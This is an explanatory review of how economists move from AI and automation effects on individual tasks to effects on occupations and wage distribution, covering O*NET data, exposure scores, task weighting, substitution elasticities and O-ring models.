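# How the Automation of Tasks Adds Up to Effects on Occupations and on the Distribution of Wages

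## Why do effects on tasks not translate directly into effects on jobs and wages?

Most measurements of automation concern tasks, which are units of work, such as reviewing a contract, that a person or a machine can perform. Employers, however, hire people for jobs made up of many tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker's wage may rise or fall, depending on which tasks remain, how many other people can do them, and how much more customers buy once the product becomes cheaper. Since the early 2000s, labour economists have developed the task approach, a family of models and data sources for working out how changes in tasks affect pay and employment in each occupation and, in turn, the distribution of wages across an economy.

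### Tasks, occupations and bundles

A lawyer's tasks might include reviewing documents, meeting clients and planning strategy. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing various tasks, and stresses that skills produce nothing until someone applies them to a task. An occupation, such as lawyer, is a recognised type of job that economists treat as a bundle of tasks done by the same worker. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) points out that the proportions in the bundle can vary, since a lawyer can divide effort between research, drafting and client communication in different ways and still deliver work of the same value.

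Task bundling means that one worker must perform several tasks and earns a single wage for all of them. A lawyer who is brilliant at strategy but poor with clients still has to meet clients. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of professionals who travel for work and file their own expense claims, though this is not what they were hired to do, because only they know what each expense was for. Autor and Thompson think bundles probably exist because of the difficulty of communicating such information and the need to do some tasks in the same place or at the same time, but their model takes the bundles as given.

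Automation transfers a task from workers to machines, as when software reads documents that a lawyer used to read. Augmentation raises what a worker produces per hour in a task the worker still performs, as when a search tool lets the lawyer read documents twice as fast. Augmentation does not necessarily benefit workers. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a better drill, which makes workers more productive only at drilling. If customers want little more drilling at the lower price, the drillers' wages can fall.

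Exposure is a score for how far a technology could perform or speed up a task, or the weighted sum of such scores over an occupation. The most widely used scores for language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023). It counts a task as exposed if access to a language-model tool would cut the time the task takes by at least half with no loss of quality (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. The definition does not separate automation from augmentation, so document review gets the same score whether the lawyer ends up reading twice as many documents or none.

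### The O\*NET database

Nearly all research of this kind on the United States, and a good deal on other countries, relies on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The August 2026 release of its *Task Statements* file had 18,838 entries, each of which briefly describes a duty and belongs to exactly one occupation. The duties of massage therapists, for example, include developing treatment plans, maintaining records and referring clients to other therapists. O\*NET's classification has 1,016 occupations, but the data are incomplete for some of them. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had all the data they needed for only 876.

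Job holders and occupational experts rate the tasks for relevance, importance and frequency. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale, and "supplemental" otherwise. The Department updates these ratings in batches. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists 205 occupations with new task ratings in the August release, so the database always mixes recent ratings with older ones.

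O\*NET's published ratings are averages over an occupation, so two lawyers with different strengths look identical in them. O\*NET also does not record how long one instance of a task takes. Each task statement belongs to a single occupation, so a duty that two occupations share appears twice, often in different words, and the researcher has to decide whether it is the same task. The descriptions also reflect American workplaces. Lund and colleagues describe how a study of Danish firms had to leave out occupations whose American and international classifications did not match cleanly. They also note that O\*NET has no separate category for the data workers on whose labour AI systems depend.

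### Two kinds of complement

Economists use the words "substitute" and "complement" for two separate relations here, and arguments about automation often slide from one to the other.

Within a single task, a machine can substitute for a worker or complement one. Software that reviews documents unaided substitutes for the lawyer in that task, whereas a search tool that the lawyer uses complements the lawyer's work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, with autopilot systems, which make pilots more valuable.

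The other relation is between the tasks within a job. More document review usually cannot make up for less strategy, because a client whose lawyer has read every page but has no plan for the trial is still poorly served. Review and strategy are therefore complements, whether a person or a machine does the reviewing.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) states that the effect of cheaper computing on human work depends both on how computers substitute for or complement workers in specific tasks and on how those tasks substitute for one another. These two relations can have opposite effects. A machine may replace the lawyer entirely in review but, by supplying plenty of cheap review, raise the value of an hour of strategy. One of the paper's examples is that comprehensive bibliographic searches improve the quality of legal research. Calling AI "a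 complement to lawyers" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which relation is meant.

The elasticity of substitution between two tasks is the percentage by which the ratio in which firms use them changes when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose document review becomes 10% cheaper relative to strategy. At an elasticity of 0.5, firms raise the ratio of review to strategy by only about 5%, so relative spending on review falls. At an elasticity of 2, they raise the ratio by about 23%, and relative spending on review rises. At exactly one, relative spending stays the same. Economists call tasks complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one. Some papers use the terms more loosely. Autor, Levy and Murnane set the elasticity at one and still speak of complements, meaning that more of one task raises the productivity of an extra hour spent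 on the other.

### From a task score to the wage distribution

To get from what a technology can do to a claim about inequality, researchers have to score each task, score each occupation, predict each occupation's wage and employment, and then predict the distribution of wages. Each step requires an assumption that the scores themselves cannot justify.

Researchers who score tasks assume that raters judge feasibility correctly and that employers will do what is feasible. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used robots heavily in its Japanese car plants but relied much more on workers in India. The robots were equally capable in both countries, but Indian wages were about a tenth of Japanese ones. Ratings can also vary widely. Lund and colleagues report a test in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 scoring rules to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and mean exposure differed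 by a factor of 3.6 between models. A study that uses only one of these sets of scores is subject to that uncertainty but doesn't show it.

**Scoring occupations.** Researchers who score an occupation from its tasks assume that the task list covers the whole job and that the task scores can be added up with suitable weights. The choice of weights alone can change the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find that 44% of massage therapists' tasks count as exposed, but only 16% of their working time. The completeness of the list is a deeper problem, because some of what makes a person competent at a job is never listed as a task. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". In the test by Yin and colleagues, the models' results differed most for supervisory roles and for jobs that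 mix mental with physical work, where one would expect a list of separate tasks to leave out the most.

Predicting an occupation's wage and employment requires assumptions about how its tasks combine, how customers respond to lower prices and who can enter the occupation. In a hypothetical example, a lawyer spends 40 hours on each case: 16 on document review, 10 on client meetings and 14 on strategy. Weighted by time, the lawyer's exposure is 40%. If software takes over all the review at negligible cost, a case needs only 24 hours of a lawyer's time, so each lawyer can handle 1.67 cases a week instead of one. The exposure score is the same however many cases clients bring, but the effect on employment is not. If clients bring as many cases as before, firms need 40% fewer lawyers. If lower fees attract two-thirds more cases, employment does not change, and if they attract more than that, it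 grows.

The effect on wages is equally uncertain. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude from their review of the literature that it depends on expertise, the specialised capability that a task requires. If document review was the easy part of a lawyer's job, automating it leaves work that fewer people can do, and pay can rise. If document review was the part that took years to learn, automating it lets more people qualify as lawyers, and pay tends to fall.

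The last step is to predict the wage distribution. The simplest method changes only the wages of the exposed occupations, which assumes that nobody changes occupation and that no other wage or price responds. But lawyers who lose work may look for jobs in compliance departments, for example, which pushes down wages there. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo call these ripple effects. Because of them, automation may hurt even workers whose own tasks can't be automated. An occupation's average wage can also mislead, because it rises when the lowest-paid workers leave, even if nobody gets a raise.

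### How tasks entered the economics of inequality

Before the task approach, the standard account of wage inequality divided workers into skilled and unskilled and treated technology as making one or both groups more productive. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo note that in the standard models, technical progress that favours skilled workers always raises the real wages of unskilled workers too, even as the gap widens. But the real wages of less-educated American workers stagnated or fell over several decades.

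Autor, Levy and Murnane shifted attention from the type of worker to the content of the work. They called a task routine if a machine can carry it out by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Their model fits into one line:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R and N are routine and nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β, a number between zero and one, is the weight of nonroutine work. R and C are added because a unit of computer capital perfectly replaces a unit of labour in routine tasks. Routine and nonroutine task inputs are multiplied, with an elasticity of substitution of one between them. As computers become cheaper, C grows, the routine wage falls with the price of computing, and nonroutine work becomes more productive.

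They matched census and labour-force surveys to the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O\*NET. Between 1970 and 1998, the average American job moved down 8.7 percentile points in the 1960 ranking for routine cognitive work and up 11.5 points in the ranking for nonroutine interactive work, such as managing and persuading. They calculated that changes in tasks could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates over the period. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations, which statistics on job titles alone would have missed.

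Their data described occupations, but in their model workers were free to specialise, and each supplied whichever of routine or nonroutine work paid better. They mention in a footnote a rival model by Borghans and ter Weel in which the tasks are inseparable, so that computers change wages without directly changing how workers divide their time. Economists could therefore have treated jobs as bundles from early on, but most of the literature treated tasks as separable.

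Daron Acemoglu and David Autor gave the approach its standard form in 2011. In Autor's later summary, tasks range from simple to complex, and workers have low, middle or high skill. More skilled workers have a comparative advantage in more complex tasks. Each task goes to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, so low-skilled workers do the simplest tasks, high-skilled workers do the most complex, and middle-skilled workers do those in between. When machines become the cheapest way to do some of the middle tasks, the displaced workers crowd into tasks that suit them less, which pushes their wages down. Automation also makes the tasks it takes over cheaper, which raises the value of all the tasks people still do and pushes wages up. Middle-skilled workers can lose on balance even though total output rises.

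The model is easy to solve because it assigns each task separately to its cheapest performer. Tasks affect one another only through wages and prices, so two dividing points and three wages describe the entire labour market. If tasks were bundled, a firm would have to compare the costs of whole bundles, and a worker's earnings would depend on a full profile of skills, most of which no survey records.

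The canonical models of automation gain simplicity by leaving out occupations. Autor and Thompson call the underlying assumption "atomistic task assignment", and point out that it rules out two skill groups doing the same task, although partners in law firms and their clerks both file expense claims. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) summarise automation's effect on labour in these models as "first-order bad, second-order okay": workers lose tasks, but higher productivity may make up for some of the loss. The models therefore imply that two occupations that lose similar tasks should fare alike. Autor and Thompson begin with two that did not, accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine record-keeping that computers could take over. The accounting clerks were left mainly with problem-solving that requires training, and the inventory clerks with counting, weighing and stocking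 shelves. Between 1980 and 2018, real wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks.

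## How large a share of a job is a given task?

To score an occupation, researchers take a weighted sum of the scores of its tasks. For an occupation with n tasks, whose scores are a₁ to aₙ, the formula is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A is the occupation's exposure, and w₁ to wₙ are the task weights, which add up to one. A task with a weight of 0.2 counts for a fifth of the job. Researchers disagree about what the weights should measure, and the task scores also depend on a separate weighting decision.

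### The scores that go into the sum

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had human raters and GPT-4 sort tasks into three groups. A task is in E1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time needed, and in E2 if doing so would require software built on top of a language model. All other tasks are in E0.

An E0 task scores 0 and an E1 task scores 1. For E2 tasks the paper tries 0, ½ and 1, and prefers ½ because someone still has to invest in building the software. According to the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if E2 tasks score 0, and 49% do if they score 1. The well-known figure of 19% comes from scoring them ½.

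### Five ways to weight the same job

Suppose a barber has only four tasks, and software could speed up two of them: recording payments and ordering supplies. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Exposed | O\*NET type | Importance (1 to 5) | Times a day | Minutes each time | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting hair | No | Core | 4.8 | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| Sterilising instruments | No | Core | 4.7 | 12 | 3 | 36 |
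| Recording payments | Yes | Core | 3.5 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Ordering supplies | Yes | Supplemental | 2.8 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 |

With equal weights, the barber is 50% exposed, because two of the four tasks are exposed. Eloundou and colleagues give supplemental tasks half the weight of core tasks, which gives 43%. Weighting by importance, as Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock did in 2018, gives 40%. Weighting by frequency gives 34%. Weighting by working time gives 6%, since the two exposed tasks take up 24 of the barber's 420 minutes.

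The first three results are close together because those weights cannot vary much. A core task can count for at most twice as much as a supplemental one, and on a five-point scale no task can count for more than five times as much as another. The minutes in the table, by contrast, differ by a factor of 30. O\*NET asks workers to rate how important a task is for performing the occupation without defining "important", so a barber can reasonably rate sterilising almost as highly as cutting hair. Eloundou and colleagues attributed barbers' fairly high exposure in their results to ignoring importance. When they ran one set of analyses with importance weights, their findings did not change significantly.

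The sum measures a quantity of labour only if tasks are weighted by time, so time is the right weight for questions about hours of work. If software halves the time that the two exposed tasks take, the barber saves 12 minutes a day. That is 3% of the working day, or half of the 6% that those tasks take up. With equal weights, the same calculation would give a saving of 25%, which is obviously wrong. But O\*NET records how often workers do a task, not how long it takes them. Two papers from 2026 address this gap in different ways.

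### Weighting by frequency alone

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate how an occupation's labour input divides among its tasks. O\*NET asks job holders whether they do a task and, if so, how often, in seven categories from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Bouquet and Sheffi convert these answers into times per year, from 1 for the rarest category to 2,080 for the most frequent, and count workers who never do the task as zero. A task's share is its average number of occurrences per year divided by the total for all tasks in the occupation.

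This share equals the share of working time only if every task in the occupation takes equally long. In the example, the barber would appear to spend a third of the day recording payments, because a one-minute entry counts as much as a half-hour haircut. Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by recalculating the shares with nonroutine tasks taking longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares when nonroutine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. They argue that frequency dominates because it varies by a factor of about two thousand, whereas durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. That limit seems too low, since a lawyer may spend three minutes on a phone call and a whole day in court. The test also keeps all routine tasks equal in length, so it would not correct the share of time the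 barber appears to spend recording payments.

By this measure, the three most frequent tasks account for about 31% of the work in an average occupation, and the top five for 46%. The paper combines these shares with census data on employment and pay. Tasks in group E2 make up 42% of labour input but 51% of the wage bill, because they are more common in well-paid occupations. To calculate the wage-bill figure, the paper divides each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to their shares. This treats an hour of a surgeon's paperwork as worth the same as an hour of surgery, so the figure cannot show what any single task earns.

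Bouquet and Sheffi use wages to check their weights. With their weights, hourly pay is about 6% higher for each standard deviation increase in the concentration of an occupation's work in fewer tasks, after adjusting for education, industry, routine content and other differences. With importance weights the association is about −4%, and with core and supplemental weights it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The choice of weights can therefore reverse a finding about pay. It is less clear that the positive result is the correct one. Bouquet and Sheffi say the effect could go either way in theory, since a narrow job may reflect either deep expertise or a production line that has removed the need for skill.

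### Estimating how long each task takes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to supply the missing durations. They estimate the time a worker spends on a task each day by multiplying how many times the worker does it by how long it takes each time. They take the frequencies from O\*NET and adjust them for the hours people in each occupation work.

To estimate durations, they first asked a language model how long each task takes. Combined with the O\*NET frequencies, its answers added up to more hours than people work. They therefore asked the model, GPT-5.2, the easier question of which task in each pair within an occupation takes longer to do once. It could also answer "same" or "can't tell". They discarded those two answers, along with any choice to which the model gave a probability below 70%. They then ranked the tasks by how many of the remaining comparisons each one won, using a voting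 rule known as the Copeland method.

A ranking contains no minutes. To get them, the researchers used a linear programme, a method for finding the best values of several unknowns under a set of linear constraints. With f for a task's daily frequency and d for the hours one instance takes, the programme for each occupation is:

- maximise d(longest task) − d(shortest task)
- subject to f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ = 7
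- and dᵢ ≥ dⱼ + ε whenever task i ranks above task j
- and no d below zero.

The budget is seven hours rather than eight, to leave room for breaks and for work that O\*NET does not list. The small number ε keeps tasks at different ranks from having the same length. Many sets of durations may satisfy the constraints, so the first line selects one by giving any spare time to the longest task. When the researchers instead made the day as even as the constraints allow, the overall distribution of exposure across occupations hardly changed.

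In 64% of occupations the constraints contradicted one another. For example, with 20 ranked tasks and a minimum gap of three minutes, the longest task must take at least 57 minutes, and doing it seven times a day uses nearly all the available time. In these cases the researchers dropped ranking constraints one task at a time, starting from the shortest, until a solution existed, so the published time shares for most occupations do not follow the full ranking.

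Even with the constraints, the solution is not unique. For each occupation, the researchers searched for the solution furthest from the one they report. It was 1.5 hours away on average and about six hours away in the worst case, measured as a straight-line distance across all tasks. An average of 1.5 hours is a substantial part of a seven-hour day, though the researchers describe the range of solutions as small.

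They also compared the results with workers' judgements. They recruited full-time workers online from five occupations, kept the 10 or 11 in each who passed comprehension and consistency checks, and had them compare pairs of tasks in the same way as the model. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A tau of 0.50 means that the two rankings put three quarters of pairs in the same order. Tau was 0.66 for human resources managers, 0.61 for secretaries, 0.58 for lawyers, 0.57 for software developers and 0.50 for customer service representatives. The result for customer service representatives narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. The average worker agreed with the workers' combined ranking to about the same extent, with values from 0.46 to 0.67.

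This is reasonable evidence that a language model can tell which office tasks take longer, but weaker evidence for the time shares themselves. The workers ranked single instances of tasks and never reported how many hours they spend on anything, and all five occupations involve mainly desk work. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.55 with time shares that Tamkin and McCrory had obtained by asking a language model directly. However, the researchers had chosen the 70% cut-off partly because it increased agreement with those estimates, so this comparison is not independent.

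The frequencies also introduce errors. Airline pilots monitor their instruments continuously, but in the data they do so 5.26 times a day, and it is unclear what counts as one "instance" of monitoring. Multiplying two averages assumes that workers who do a task more often take as long over each instance as everyone else. If they are faster, the method overstates the time spent on the task. Finally, a single set of shares per occupation does not capture differences in how its workers spend their days.

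### What changes when time is the weight

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replace core and supplemental weights with time shares, measured exposure falls for most occupations but rises for the most exposed ones.

| Occupation | Exposed, core and supplemental weights | Exposed, time weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
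| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Telemarketers | 90% | 86% |

Forest workers spend their days felling trees and driving machinery, and their exposed tasks, such as keeping tallies of trees, take little time. Analysing statistics and calculating premiums, which are exposed, fill most of actuaries' hours, although most of their tasks that involve other people, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies, are not exposed. An exposed task here is one that AI could shorten by at least half, so the actuaries' 89% means that AI could save them at least 44% of their working time. For massage therapists, it could save at least 8%.

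When tasks are weighted by time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations drop off the list. Nine of the 11 are clerical or customer service occupations, and the occupations that join it include actuaries, economists, statisticians and credit analysts. The change matters for public debate because newspapers and government reports often reproduce such lists. Some occupations drop off even though their exposure rises. The exposure of bookkeeping clerks, for example, rises from 76% to 80%, but the score needed to make the list rises from 73% to 87%. The exposure of brokerage clerks, desktop publishers and information security engineers also rises, but not by enough to keep them on the list.

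Other results hardly depend on the weights. Under either set, the 25 least exposed occupations are the same, and exposure is strongly correlated with an occupation's need for reading and writing but only weakly with its need for science. This fits what Eloundou and colleagues found when they tried importance weights. Crude weights are probably good enough for studies that look for a pattern across hundreds of occupations, but they are not good enough for a claim about a particular occupation. Even the time-based figure for actuaries still depends on a language model's ranking that no actuary has checked.

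The two 2026 papers also disagree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their time shares with O\*NET frequency alone, the basis of Bouquet and Sheffi's weights. The two rankings of tasks had a statistically significant correlation in only 131 of 876 occupations. The average correlation in those occupations was −0.32, so the tasks that workers did most often tended to take up less of their time. If the estimated durations are roughly right, frequency alone is a poor substitute for time. Importance was significantly correlated with time in 504 occupations, with an average correlation of 0.47 among them. The division into core and supplemental tasks explained just 1.3% of the variation in time.

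### Scoring occupations whole: the dispute over 47% and 9%

An earlier and better-known dispute began with *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which scored whole occupations and used no task weights. Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. Frey and Osborne trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from nine O\*NET variables that describe what was difficult for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of US workers.

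The classifier reproduced the labels well for occupations left out of its training data. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine variables, but it does not show whether the researchers had judged the technology correctly.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that workers in the same occupation do different tasks, and that many in occupations classed as high-risk do work that is hard to automate. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report their own tasks, and found that only 9% of US workers faced an automation risk above 70%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%.

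Arntz and colleagues reached the lower figure without reassessing any task or technology, although people often cite it as a more careful assessment of what machines can do. They started with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and assigned them to the American workers in the survey by occupation. The distribution still looked much like the original, with most workers at either very high or very low risk, so the change of data does not explain the gap. They then regressed these probabilities on workers' reported tasks and other characteristics, including education, income and firm size, and replaced each worker's original probability with the regression's prediction. This replacement moved most workers towards the middle of the scale, leaving few above the 70% line.

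The first effect of the replacement, which the researchers wanted, is that a regression on individual tasks gives lower scores to workers whose jobs involve group work or face-to-face contact. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a risk of 98% and retail salespeople a risk of 92%, but only 24% of the clerks and 4% of the salespeople have jobs with neither. Such contact may not protect workers, though, since cashiers deal with customers all day and self-checkout machines still replace them.

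The other effect is purely statistical. Predictions from a regression vary less than the data they are fitted to, unless the fit is perfect. Suppose half of all workers are in occupations with a risk of 95% and half in occupations with a risk of 5%. Half of all workers also deal with customers, and 30% of these are in the high-risk occupations, compared with 70% of those who don't. A regression of risk on customer contact then predicts a risk of 32% for workers who deal with customers and 68% for the rest. The average risk is still 50%, but the share of workers above the 70% line falls from half to zero, even though workers' tasks and the abilities of machines are the same.

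Imprecise data make this effect stronger. The survey gave only broad occupation codes, so Arntz and colleagues had to assign each worker several possible probabilities and let an algorithm give more weight to those closest to the regression's prediction. They attribute the gap to differences in tasks within occupations, but their method cannot separate these from the statistical effect. A later OECD study, *Automation, skills use and training*, used finer occupation codes and variables closer to those the original experts had discussed. Estimates of this kind put about 14% of workers across some thirty countries at high risk, still far below 47%.

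Neither figure is a reliable count of jobs at risk. The 47% does not account for any differences between workers in the same occupation. Any mistakes in the original 70 labels also affect the 9%, which depends heavily on a cut-off taken from a distribution of a very different shape.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Weights based on even perfect time diaries would measure only how long each task takes, not how much other tasks depend on it. The barber in the example spends 36 minutes a day, about 9% of the working day, sterilising instruments, but cannot cut hair safely without doing so. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they note that some tasks have to be finished before others can start.

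A weighted sum cannot represent this, because each task adds its own amount to the total regardless of what happens to the rest. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, give the example of a task made up of five activities, four of which AI can do entirely and one of which it cannot do at all. The average score is 0.8, but a person still has to be there for the fifth activity, so they score the task at 0, the minimum of the five. But they score occupations with a sum of task scores weighted by importance. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, nine fully automatable and one that only a person can do, therefore scores 0.9 in their index, even if the nine are worthless without the tenth.

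## What happens to the value of the tasks that remain?

In most jobs, doing more of one task can make up to some extent for doing less of another. A lawyer with unlimited document review, for example, may find a decisive letter and need a less ingenious strategy. Nine automated tasks are worthless without the tenth only if no such substitution is possible. The formulas below write the elasticity of substitution between tasks as ρ (rho), which is zero when tasks must be done in fixed proportions.

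### Output when one task gets faster

Suppose a job has n tasks and its output is

Y = [v₁^(1/ρ) x₁^((ρ−1)/ρ) + … + vₙ^(1/ρ) xₙ^((ρ−1)/ρ)]^(ρ/(ρ−1))

Here x₁ is the amount of the first task that the worker does, v₁ is that task's importance for the output, and so on up to task n. Koren and colleagues combine tasks in the same way. If one unit of the first task takes b₁ hours, a worker who divides the day so as to produce as much as possible needs

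H = [v₁b₁^(1−ρ) + … + vₙbₙ^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ))

hours per unit of output. Each term inside the brackets, divided by the sum of them all, is the share of working time that goes to that task. Now suppose a new tool cuts the time for one task to a fraction c of what it was. That task's term changes by a factor of c^(1−ρ), and the other terms stay the same. If the task used to take up a share s of working time, output per hour therefore rises by the factor

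G = [(1−s) + s·c^(1−ρ)]^(1/(ρ−1))

At ρ = 0, G equals 1/[(1−s) + sc], the same result as adding up the hours. The formula divides by zero at ρ = 1, but G approaches (1/c)^s as ρ approaches 1. The fraction c should include any time spent instructing the tool and checking its work, since that time comes out of the same working day.

The lawyer in the earlier example spent 16 of 40 hours on document review, so s = 0.4. The table shows the factor G for three speeds of review, and the share of time review takes at the fastest of them.

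| Elasticity ρ | G at c = 0.9 | G at c = 0.5 | G at c = 0.05 | Review's share of time at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 2.10 | 13% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.32 | 3.31 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 8.60 | 93% |

If the tool saves a tenth of the time, the elasticity makes no visible difference. If it saves half, the results differ by 12% at most. If it saves 95%, the largest is more than five times the smallest. An approximation shows why. With g for the natural logarithm of 1/c, the logarithm of G is roughly

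sg + ½(ρ−1)s(1−s)g²

The elasticity appears only in the second term, which grows with the square of the gain. How tasks combine therefore matters little when a tool makes one task slightly faster, but when machines do almost all of the task, the effect depends mainly on how tasks combine.

Below an elasticity of one, G also has a ceiling of (1−s)^(−1/(1−ρ)), however fast the task becomes, because the tasks that stay slow are a bottleneck. For the lawyer, the ceiling is 1.67 at ρ = 0 and 2.78 at ρ = 0.5. At an elasticity of one or more, there is no ceiling.

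The last column shows that the lawyer's time can shift in either direction. With fixed proportions, the lawyer almost stops reviewing documents and spends the time on clients and strategy. At an elasticity of 2, the lawyer does little except review, since that is now the most productive use of an hour. Koren and colleagues derive the general rule that getting better at a task raises its share of a worker's time only if the elasticity is above one. They compare this to Jevons' paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. A lawyer may spend little time on review because they are bad at it or because they are very quick, so hours are a poor guide to skill.

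### What is known about the elasticity

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, applied a formula of this type to its usage data in the January 2026 report of its Economic Index. It estimated how much Claude speeds up each task, assumed no change for tasks without data, and combined the tasks in each occupation, weighting them by their estimated share of work time. With an elasticity of 1, the formula implies that US labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster for a decade. The increase would be only 0.7 to 0.9 points with an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 points with an elasticity of 1.5.

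The figures for 0.5 may be too low, which would exaggerate the gap between them and the 1.8 points. According to a footnote, Anthropic raised each speedup to the power (ρ−1)/ρ, whereas the formula above uses ρ−1. Anthropic's exponent is correct if workers keep spending the same hours on each task. With hours fixed in this way, an elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as fixed proportions do when workers can move their time between tasks. For the lawyer with c = 0.05, the factor would be 1.61 with fixed hours, instead of 2.10 with movable time. Estimates of this kind can therefore differ because of what researchers assume about moving time, as well as which elasticity they choose.

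The choice has little evidence behind it. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models the automation of AI research, calibrated models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. These values come from estimates of how capital substitutes for labour across the whole economy. Those estimates also reflect shifts between products and firms, so they may differ greatly from the elasticity between a lawyer's review and strategy. Using a single elasticity for a whole job is also a simplification. For example, a barber can make up for a quick consultation with a careful haircut, but can't replace sterilising with more cutting.

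The formula also assumes that workers divided their time optimally before the tool arrived. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that such theoretical models derive time use from this kind of assumption and are not meant to describe how people actually spend the day.

### When task qualities multiply

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) considers how well people do tasks, whereas so far tasks have differed only in quantity. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, summarises Kremer's idea that if a product requires many steps and each has to go well, the qualities of the steps multiply. Suppose a product has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. Workers who get each step right 99% of the time turn out about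 90 good units in a hundred, while those who get each step right 95% of the time turn out about 60.

Because the qualities multiply, improving one step is worth more the better the other steps are. This gives good workers a reason to team up with each other, a result that *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends to workers with two tasks each. The multiplication also matters for automation. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes Autor's 2015 argument that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

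In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea to the tasks within one person's job. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task depends on how much time the worker spends on it. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, and the worker then spends the freed time on the remaining tasks. They call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a worker has eight hours to divide among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. The worker does best by spending two hours on each task, which gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine of quality 1 takes over one task, the worker can spend 2.67 hours on each of the other three, and output is 1 × 2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67, or about 19. Output rises by almost a fifth even though the machine does its task only half as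 well as the worker did. Any machine with a quality above 0.84 would raise output.

Multiplication corresponds to an elasticity of one in the earlier formula, so these tasks are complements only in the looser sense that more of one makes the others more productive. The gain is large because of another assumption, that doubling the time spent on every task multiplies output by 16. In the constant-elasticity formula, output would only double. If one takes the fourth root of output, so that twice the time gives twice the output, the machine still raises output through the focus mechanism, but by 4% instead of 19%.

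Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt several machines together even when the technology improves smoothly. Suppose machines of quality 2 each rent for 23 units of output. One machine would raise output from 16 to 38, and that gain of 22 doesn't cover its rent. Two machines would raise output to 64, and that gain of 48 covers their combined rent of 46. The firm therefore rents two machines or none. The second machine adds more than the first because the worker is already doing the remaining tasks better by the time it arrives. If quality improves gradually and the rent stays the same, the firm rents no machines at a quality of 1.96 and two at 1.97. A study that evaluates one tool at a time could therefore find no reason to adopt any of them.

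Gans and Goldfarb also find that labour income can rise under partial automation. In the example with one machine of quality 1, output grows by about 3 units, so the worker can gain only if the machine's rent is below 3 and the firm does not keep the difference. Firms competing for the worker would pass the difference on in wages, but they probably would not if many other people could do the three remaining tasks equally well.

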